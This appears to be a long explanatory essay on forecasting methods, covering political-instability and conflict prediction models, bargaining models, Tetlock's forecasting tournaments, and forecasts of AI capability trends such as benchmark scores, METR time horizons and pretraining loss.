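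Because onsets are so rare, they borrowed a method that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three countries in the same region that stayed stable at the time, then looked for facts known two years earlier that distinguished the two groups. After trying many variables, they kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in a partial democracy split into hostile factions than in a full autocracy.

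The four-variable model correctly classified about 82% of both the onsets and the stable cases. On nearly the same data, a model using the variables from a leading study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, which include income, population and mountainous terrain, correctly classified about 71% of each. Neural networks, a much more flexible method, did not do substantially better than the four-variable model.

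This was only partly a win for theory. Goldstone and colleagues began with the idea that a united regime can defeat almost any rebellion, so divisions among the elite matter more than the rebels' resources, and the variable for factions fits that idea. But they chose the final four variables for their accuracy, after a wide search. They had also expected to need a complicated model, with different versions for different kinds of crisis.

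They also ran an out-of-sample test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model's weights from earlier data only and ranked every eligible country by risk. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 happened in countries the model had placed in the top fifth. The test was not fully out of sample, because they had chosen the four variables using data that included 17 of the 21 onsets.

Bowlsby and colleagues re-tested the model in 2020 and found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time, so forecasters need to keep revising and re-testing such models. In this case, the structural break appeared within a few years of an apparently successful test.

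### Why most of the alarms were false

Even when the model's accuracy peaked at 80%, most of its alarms could have been false, because onsets are rare. If 2% of 160 countries will have an onset, that is 3.2 countries, and a model that catches 80% of onsets will flag 2.6 of them. If it also clears 80% of the 156.8 stable countries, it will wrongly flag 31.4. Only 2.6 of its 34 alarms, about 7.5%, will be right.

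The results for 1995–2004 were almost exactly like this:

| Model's risk ranking | Onset followed | No onset | Share with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

Always forecasting "no onset" would have been right in 98.3% of these cases, compared with 81% for the model, but it would have missed all 21 crises. A fairer comparison turns the model's alarms into probabilities. Giving 7.2% to the flagged countries and 0.3% to the rest produces a Brier score of 0.0158, compared with 0.0166 for giving every country the base rate of 1.7%. The model's score is about 5% better, though this slightly overstates its accuracy because the probabilities come from the same decade as the outcomes.

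The ranking could still be useful. A flagged country was about 24 times as likely to have a crisis as an unflagged one. A foreign ministry that acted on every alarm would respond to 13 false alarms for each real one. That would be reasonable if the response were to assign another analyst, but not if it were to evacuate the embassy.

### A dispute about how to draw a curve

In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) tested whether theory improves forecasts. They used event data (records of individual protests, clashes and government actions) to build a small model based on theories of how conflicts escalate. They reported that it forecast the start of civil wars better than both models chosen without theory and models based on countries' structural characteristics.

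Even if this result holds, it does not favour structural theories. The escalation model follows a process as it unfolds, and Blair and Sambanis concluded that process can substitute for structure over short periods. This makes sense because infant mortality and regime type hardly change from month to month, so they can show which countries are at risk but not when a crisis is near.

Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, re-examined the work and reached the opposite conclusion. They found several mistakes and said the main result depended entirely on using smoothed accuracy curves.

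The curve in question is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw one, a researcher ranks all cases by the risk the model gives them, picks a cut-off, and calculates the share of onsets and the share of peaceful cases that fall above it. Repeating this for cut-offs from the top of the ranking to the bottom gives the points that form the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen onset above a randomly chosen peaceful case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

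When there are few onsets, the curve looks like a staircase, since it jumps each time the cut-off passes one. Some researchers replace the staircase with a smooth curve, often by assuming that the scores of each group follow a bell-shaped distribution. Here is an invented example with only four onsets:

| | Share of peaceful cases ranked below each onset | Area, staircase | Area, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
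| Model A | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Model B | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model A scores better on the staircase, and Model B scores better on the smooth curve. Model A found three onsets easily but missed the fourth badly. That miss widens the bell-shaped distribution fitted to Model A's onset scores, which implies more misses like it. Smoothing removes some of the effect of luck in a small sample if the scores do follow a bell-shaped distribution, but adds error if they don't.

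Beger and colleagues corrected the mistakes, used the standard staircase curves, and found that several of the models without theory beat the escalation model. Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that the choice of curve is subjective and that their model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of measures.

If the winner depends on how the curve is drawn, the models are probably close in accuracy. The area under the curve also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are right. Doubling every probability wouldn't change the ranking or the area, but it could make the Brier score much worse. Both sides agree that forecasting is a good way to test theories, and Blair and Sambanis describe the value of theory as a hypothesis rather than an assumption.

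### The first VIEWS competition

Competitions remove one source of dispute, because entrants commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the results. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), ran the first one for armed conflict. *The Results of a Prediction Competition...* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) summarises it. Teams had until September 2020 to forecast how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021, some for whole countries and others for squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

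An independent committee judged the entries by their average squared error. At the country level, Ettensperger won with an entry that combined several models, followed by Mueller and Rauh, who extracted early signs of tension from news reports. At the level of squares, D'Orazio and Lin won with models that relied mainly on the past pattern of violence and chose their settings automatically, but they did poorly at the country level. None of the winners used a structural theory of conflict. Knowledge of causes helped with part of the task, since an entry by Hultman, Leis and Nilsson that included peacekeeping operations was among the better ones at forecasting increases in violence.

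Whether the entries beat a forecast of "no change" depends on the scoring rule. The organisers designed a new measure that sums the absolute errors and adds a penalty for getting the direction wrong. On this measure, "no change" beat every entry at the country level, and the judges set the measure aside as unsuitable. Part of the explanation is that forecasts of the most typical outcome score well on absolute error. Suppose there is an 87% chance of no change and a 13% chance of an increase of one unit. A forecast of the average, 0.13, has an average absolute error of 0.23, compared with 0.13 for "no change". On squared error, the average does better, with 0.113 compared with 0.13 for "no change".

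A few events also dominated the results. Fighting that broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 killed more than 1,300 people in a single month. Most country-level entries missed the violence that spread from Mozambique into Tanzania in October. With only six months of outcomes, one war could change a team's score considerably, although the teams ranked in much the same order in a separate test on 2017–2019.

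Vesco and colleagues concluded that models with hundreds of parameters were perhaps the best individual tools for forecasting deaths. They also found that models did particularly well if they captured the tendency of conflicts to recur and to cluster in space, even with very few predictors. Both findings can hold because a model with hundreds of parameters can use little more than the history of violence as input. The average of all the entries was a better forecast than the typical entry, but not better than the best one.

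The judges were less enthusiastic about accuracy that comes from conflict history alone. Diplomats and aid agencies cannot change how many people died last year, so a model based on that number gives them a warning but no guidance on how to respond.

### The second VIEWS competition

Forecasters in the second competition had to give a probability for every possible number of deaths, rather than a single number. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two example forecasts. The first gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths. The second gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one. Their averages, 1.2 and 0.6 deaths, are both too small to warn anyone of a disaster, but the full first forecast shows that one is possible.

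The main score extends the Brier score by adding up the squared errors in the forecast probabilities that deaths will be above 0, above 1, above 2 and so on. Lower scores are better. If nobody dies, the first forecast scores 0.012 and the second 0.36. If 120 people die, both do terribly, scoring about 118 and 119. If the first forecast's probabilities are correct, it will score 1.19 on average and the second 1.55, so recognising the small risk earns a better average score.

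Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries in June 2024, covering the 12 months to June 2025. The models ranged from simple summaries of past deaths to transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. All of them competed with simple rules, and *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), by a team that entered the competition, describes three that the organisers call "conflictology". The first treats a square's death counts from the previous 12 months as 12 equally likely forecasts. If the square had deaths in three of those months, the rule gives a 75% chance of no deaths. The second adds the history of the eight surrounding squares, and the third draws at random from the last 240 months.

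Two of the teams entered models that were almost as simple. Drauz and Becker also used each country's recent death counts, but set the number of months to look back separately for each country and forecasting distance. Bodentien and Rüter fitted a standard statistical distribution to the past counts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same article, notes that neither method can foresee a new trend. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a warning before a war starts, but it may lower their scores only a little, because 87% of country-months have no deaths.

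Hegre and colleagues planned to give equal weight to the new forecasts and to tests on 2018–2023, and to report the results in a separate article. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to a funder, says that the competition closed with an event in 2025 and that a public leaderboard lists each model's monthly and overall scores. PRIO is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on ways to release aid money automatically when the forecasts signal danger. Every false alarm would then cost money, so the organisation would have to decide how many it could afford.

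### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the creators of selectorate theory, also built a model that forecasts the outcome of particular negotiations. It needs three numbers for each actor: its position on the issue, its potential influence, and its salience, meaning how much priority it gives to the issue. Experts on the country or the topic supply them. Here is an invented dispute over a military budget, where 0 means no increase and 100 means everything the army wants:

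| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Parliament | 40 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Army | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |

The simplest forecast is the average position, weighted by the last column. This is (0 × 40 + 40 × 30 + 100 × 20)/90, or about 36.

The model also simulates the bargaining. For each pair of actors, it calculates whether one would gain by challenging the other, given who would support whom. Here the president and the army each put their full weight, 40 and 20, behind their own positions. Parliament is 40 points from the president and 60 from the army, so it supports the president, but with only a fifth of its weight, or 6. The president's chance of prevailing is therefore 46/66, or about 70%. Actors then shift their positions in response to the demands they face, and the model repeats the process.

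The reputation of Bueno de Mesquita's model rests largely on a figure from the CIA. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, said that the agency had tested the model on real forecasts and found it accurate 90% of the time. A 2007 profile published by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita is a senior fellow, cites another evaluation that reported 97% accuracy for 21 decisions by the European Community. But in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the meaning of the 90% figure "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments lacked an explanation of how accuracy was measured.

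The figure also lacks a baseline. Kesten Green, co-author of the review of simple and complex methods, pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita answers that Feder counted two kinds of success. The model and the analysts both pointed in the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases and the analysts in only half as many. Feder also reported that when the two disagreed, the model proved right. This is good evidence that the model improved on its own experts, but it does not show that it improved on a simple rule, such as the weighted average of their numbers.

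Some of the model's successes are also hard to interpret. In 2004 the Pentagon asked whether al-Qaeda would attack the United States before the November election. Bueno de Mesquita correctly said no, but a base rate would have given the same answer. A more impressive forecast, published in 1984, was that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran together after Ayatollah Khomeini died. Khomeini had already chosen someone else, and Iran specialists ridiculed the idea, but it happened five years later. This shows that the model can beat expert opinion, but one success is not enough to tell how often it does.

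### Testing the model against an average

Robert Thomson and colleagues collected experts' estimates of each government's position, influence and salience on 162 European Union issues, which let researchers compare many bargaining models on the same data. Bueno de Mesquita's original model did much worse on these issues than in the CIA's evaluation. Christopher Achen, who took part in the project, found that the weighted average did at least as well as every more complex model.

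In the 2011 article, Bueno de Mesquita tested a new version of the model with a fourth input, resolve, which measures how far each actor prefers holding firm to reaching a deal. Thomson had estimates of resolve for only nine further issues. For the rest, Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the same middling value, 50. The table shows the average error on a scale of 0 to 100, with all governments given equal influence:

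| Issues | New model | Original model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with data on resolve | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| 111 new issues | 23.4 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

The 90% figure belongs to the original model, which was clearly worse than the weighted average in every row. The new model beat the average on the nine issues with full data and on the 37 without a fallback, and was about equal to it on the larger sets. Bueno de Mesquita says one should expect this, because the model describes hard bargaining under threat, whereas EU governments meet repeatedly and trade favours. The 37 issues are the ones where he expected real confrontation.

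The new model's advantage also depends on how one measures influence. When Bueno de Mesquita used the original project's measure of voting power instead of equal influence, the new model and the weighted average tied with an error of 19.7 on the 37 issues, and the weighted average had the lower error on the 111, 24.7 against 28.0. A team led by Gerald Schneider reported that a different bargaining model had an average error of 19.5 on all 162 issues, better than both.

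The fourth input, resolve, seems to matter a great deal. On the nine issues, replacing the experts' estimates of resolve with 50 raised the new model's average error from 8.9 to 22.2. Resolve might be what forecasts of negotiations lack, but nine issues are too few to be sure. The EU had also already decided these issues, so the result does not show whether experts can judge resolve before an outcome is known.

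Bueno de Mesquita points out that even Achen's simple average uses data on influence and salience, which forecasters collect because a theory of bargaining implies that they matter. On this evidence, the theory is more useful for choosing what to measure than for simulating what happens next. Similarly, in the election forecasts described earlier, giving equal weight to many sensible variables beat more elaborate formulas.

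### Experts for facts, models for forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research had found that experts forecast politics poorly, doubted the model's record. He compared a 90% success rate to forecasting no rain in Phoenix, and asked whether the model did better than averaging people's opinions.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) accepts the finding about experts but considers it unsurprising, because experts know many facts about a country but are not trained to turn them into forecasts. He proposes that experts supply the facts and that a model with rules anyone can inspect make the forecasts. He also denies that the questions were easy, citing CIA questions such as whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. However, the dates of the CIA's forecasts are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how far in advance the model's forecasts were made.

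Part of his reply is a test against "no change". Using only data from 1980 for about 100 countries, the model forecast how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the full scale from autocracy to democracy:

| Years | Model | "No change" since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16% | 8% |
| 1991–2000 | 20% | 26% |
| 2001–2008 | 19% | 29% |

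A forecast of "no change" easily beat the model in the first decade but lost to it in the next two. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the model forecast changes too early, since they came only with the end of the Cold War. He argues more generally that statistical extrapolation fails when old patterns break down, and that a model of what actors want can do better. If so, such models would be most valuable at those times.

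The test gives this claim only weak support. Bueno de Mesquita ran it after the outcomes were public, and two of the model's four inputs came from theoretical work he published long after 1980. "No change" is also a weak baseline over 28 years, since a real forecaster would have updated it as countries changed. Many autocracies became more democratic around 1990, so predicting that they would all drift slowly towards democracy might also have beaten "no change". The model did distinguish between countries, however. It correctly predicted whether a country would change in 90 of 98 cases, while predicting change everywhere would have been right in 72. A forecast made today for the next 28 years, with the inputs published in advance, would be a much harder test.

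## What have forecasting tournaments shown about simple rules?

Simple rules have a strong record against individual forecasters as well as against models. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and from forecasting tournaments that he and others have run. In a tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

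### Expert Political Judgment

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts, most of them looking one, three or five years ahead, from 284 people who made their living by advising or commenting on politics and economics. Experts working within their own fields struggled to beat experts from other fields, and also struggled to beat the base rate for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues summarize the results this way in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and add that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts did better than chance, but so did the base rate, which takes almost no effort to apply.

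Tetlock also asked the experts how they reasoned, and sorted them into hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory, while foxes drew on several theories and were more willing to admit exceptions. Foxes made better forecasts, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

This finding counts against parsimony as a style of thinking, even though the base rate, which is a single number, did well in the same study. The two results are consistent because a base rate is a cautious forecast. Suppose a kind of event has happened in 60% of past cases and still has a 60% chance of happening. Forecasting the base rate will give an average Brier score of 0.24. A hedgehog whose theory points to the event might say 90% and would average 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A fox who weighs several arguments on each side might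 say 65% and would do almost as well as the base rate.

Foxes also reason somewhat like the election forecast that gave equal weight to 27 variables from nine models and had less error than any of the nine. They consult many theories without relying heavily on one. But the average hedgehog's score cannot show whether any particular theory forecasts well, because hedgehogs believed in many different theories, some of which contradicted each other.

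Social scientists had similar trouble with the subjects they study. In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues asked teams of researchers to forecast trends such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, month by month for a year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules such as the historical average or a straight-line trend. Teams did better if they knew the subject, relied on past data and used simpler models.

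### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, most of which closed within about a year. Tetlock helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its most accurate members became known as superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the tournament showed that organisers who keep score can find people and methods that substantially outperform baselines.

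Tetlock and colleagues estimate that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy by 25–40% and that training forecasters improves it by 8–12%. They warn that both figures come from short-range questions.

According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% misreads the original study. That study compared the analysts with the project's best method of combining forecasts, so the figure partly reflects the method. The review found surprisingly few studies that compare skilled generalists with specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

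### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters about much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, they estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all the answers.

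They compared the forecasters with two simple rules, "no change" and the base rate, and took the base rate from how often the events turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, so the base rate had the benefit of hindsight. The table shows average Brier scores:

| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
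| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three periods, specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged a score of 0.034 and generalists 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the simple rules on borders, and specialists clearly beat them on nuclear weapons at 10 and 25 years.

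Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". A flat base rate is also easy to beat on these questions, because it gives Sweden the same chance of building a nuclear bomb as North Korea.

A rule based only on whether a state had an active weapons programme would have come much closer to the specialists. Of the 21 candidates in 1997, Tetlock and colleagues name five with active programmes: North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. Giving each of those a 50% chance over 25 years and the other 16 no chance would have scored 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the flat base rate on the same candidates. This rule also benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to pick the right variable once the outcomes are known. But Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether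 a state has a weapons programme, whether it feels existentially threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could change its mind. If so, the specialists' advantage lay in knowing which few variables mattered.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that specialists did better on only one subject because expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Building a bomb requires a known series of steps, while borders change for many different local reasons.

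The evidence is thin. The 1988 group had 13 members, only four of them proliferation specialists, and the 1997 group had 34, of whom 11 specialised in proliferation and nine in border disputes. Forecasters had about a minute for each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to choose 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Based on the published averages, those three account for roughly half of the specialists' advantage at 25 years.

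The specialists' scores also depend on which events happened to occur. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because there was no nuclear war. If one had broken out between 2007 and 2022, they would have scored slightly worse than the other forecasters on the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined, 0.40 against 0.37.

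Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If one forecaster gave a 1% chance to a disaster that occurred and another gave it 10%, their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, and their logarithmic scores 4.6 and 2.3. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes a forecaster much more for treating a real danger as negligible.

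Most forecasters also adjusted too little for the length of the period. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower figures for the longer periods than their first answer implied. This error matters for any forecast of a war or coup "by 2050", since a small yearly risk can add up to a large one.

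### Did the generalists rely on one theory?

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, discusses the political scientist Etel Solingen's proposal that the generalists made weaker forecasts about nuclear weapons because they reasoned like neorealists. Neorealism, the school of Kenneth Waltz, holds that states have to protect themselves, so those that face nuclear-armed rivals and can afford a bomb should eventually build one. President Kennedy similarly projected in 1963 that there would be 25 or more nuclear powers, but there are nine today.

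Some of the average 25-year forecasts fit this explanation:

| Country | Generalists | Specialists | Declared nuclear power by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7% | 1% | No |
| South Korea | 10% | 5% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 14% | 6% | No |
| Iran | 46% | 52% | No |
| Pakistan | 51% | 71% | Yes |
| North Korea | 52% | 72% | Yes |
| Twelve other candidates | 8% | 4% | No |

Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the better forecasters were probably foxes, who also considered domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military action. But the last row shows that the generalists' average was also twice as high for the twelve other candidates, which neorealism does not single out as risks. This weakens the conclusion, because the generalists may have known less and so put their forecasts closer to the middle.

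The researchers also did not ask forecasters which theory they used. The closest they came was to ask whether power politics would continue or give way to a new era. Forecasters who expected power politics to continue gave lower chances of nuclear war, and so far their forecasts have scored better. This is weak evidence for the theory, based on one question put to 34 people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

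A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons to answer 172 questions, with deadlines from two years away to the end of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions to close, up to mid-2025.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

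The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. "No change" can easily win on such questions by luck. Suppose there are 20 independent events, each with a true chance of 3%. There is a 54% chance that none of them will happen, in which case "no change" will get a perfect score and a forecaster who correctly gave each event 3% will do slightly worse. Over many such sets of events, the forecaster would score better, but 38 questions on mixed subjects are too few to show that.

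Forecasters were badly wrong about AI. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

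| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The simple rules would not have helped on the olympiad question. The "no change" rule would have given 0%, and the trend rule had almost no trend to extend, since no AI system had come close to a medal by 2022. The rules won the tournament overall because most of the other questions were about things that changed slowly.

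Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among specialists. So a forecaster who learned from the AI questions to expect faster progress everywhere would have done worse on energy.

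The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. Accuracy on the first 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-run risks such as extinction.

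Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The specialists were probably an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out before the end.

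### Surveys and contests about AI

Researchers had asked AI experts for forecasts long before this tournament. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cited Tetlock's finding about political experts as a reason to doubt AI experts' forecasts. But it argued that AI experts could do better by using trends, because long-run progress in many technologies is surprisingly regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

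Yearly contests have since tested forecasts of AI benchmarks. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. They predicted that the MATH score would be 12.7% a year later, but it was 50.3%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in the next round, after seeing how wrong they had been.

Accounts differ on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says superforecasters missed by the widest margins, and that the public forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt came closest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. These accounts may be describing different groups of experts, but in both, almost everyone's forecasts were too low.

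Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems. The survey closed in September 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

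Most of LEAP's other questions have later deadlines, so for now it mainly shows what people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a wave that repeated one of the first survey's questions, on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Repeating a question can show how forecasts change, but not whether they are accurate.

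Wording can also spoil a survey. For its first report, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked respondents what share of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for events. The report then presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a person who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, and the report would have presented that as a 20% chance of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

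Some forecasters in these contests are now AI systems. ForecastBench, another of the Institute's projects, compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. *The copier line* compares 527 entries with the simplest possible strategy, copying the market price each forecaster had already seen, and finds that 437 did significantly worse. Because a market price summarises many people's judgments, this result shows how hard it is to improve on a good average, but it does not favour simple theories.

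### When the trend breaks

Trend extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, but several trends in AI have changed. One well-known case is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that AI scores rose from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024, which led many people to expect years of slow progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 75%.

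Even a trend that looks smooth requires the forecaster to choose a starting point. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. *METR Time Horizons* recalls that METR's headline trend at the time was a doubling every seven months, but that METR also noted a possible doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. Here is what each trend implied for November 2026, 20 months later:

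| Doubling time | Implied time horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 102 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. This figure is only roughly comparable with the earlier trends because METR had switched to harder tasks. Still, the trend from six recent points predicted it better than the trend from the whole record, provided the forecaster chose a doubling time near the middle of METR's range. A three-month doubling time would have overshot by about as much as a seven-month one undershot.

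After a later update put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, *METR Time Horizons* plotted three possible paths: the old seven-month doubling, the new rate, and a slowdown back to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's estimate in November was 3.6 months, close to the second path. Alexander Barry's study in METR's research *Notes* examines how modelling choices alter the estimated time horizons, so even the past values of this trend depend partly on method.

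Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested trends more formally. It fitted several curves, such as a straight line and a curve that bends upward, to each of four measures of AI capability, then compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mostly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This kind of test can establish that a trend has changed, but only after enough data from the new trend are available.

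The sharpest break from trend was in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend for nine months would have expected a fall of about 0.02, but on the new trend the loss fell by about 0.12.

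The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's own index showed no such break from trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. The note's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

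The reverse happened in 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability (ECI) scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, though he still finds it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A forecaster who followed loss alone would therefore have missed the 2024 jump, just as following ECI alone would have meant missing the 2026 break.

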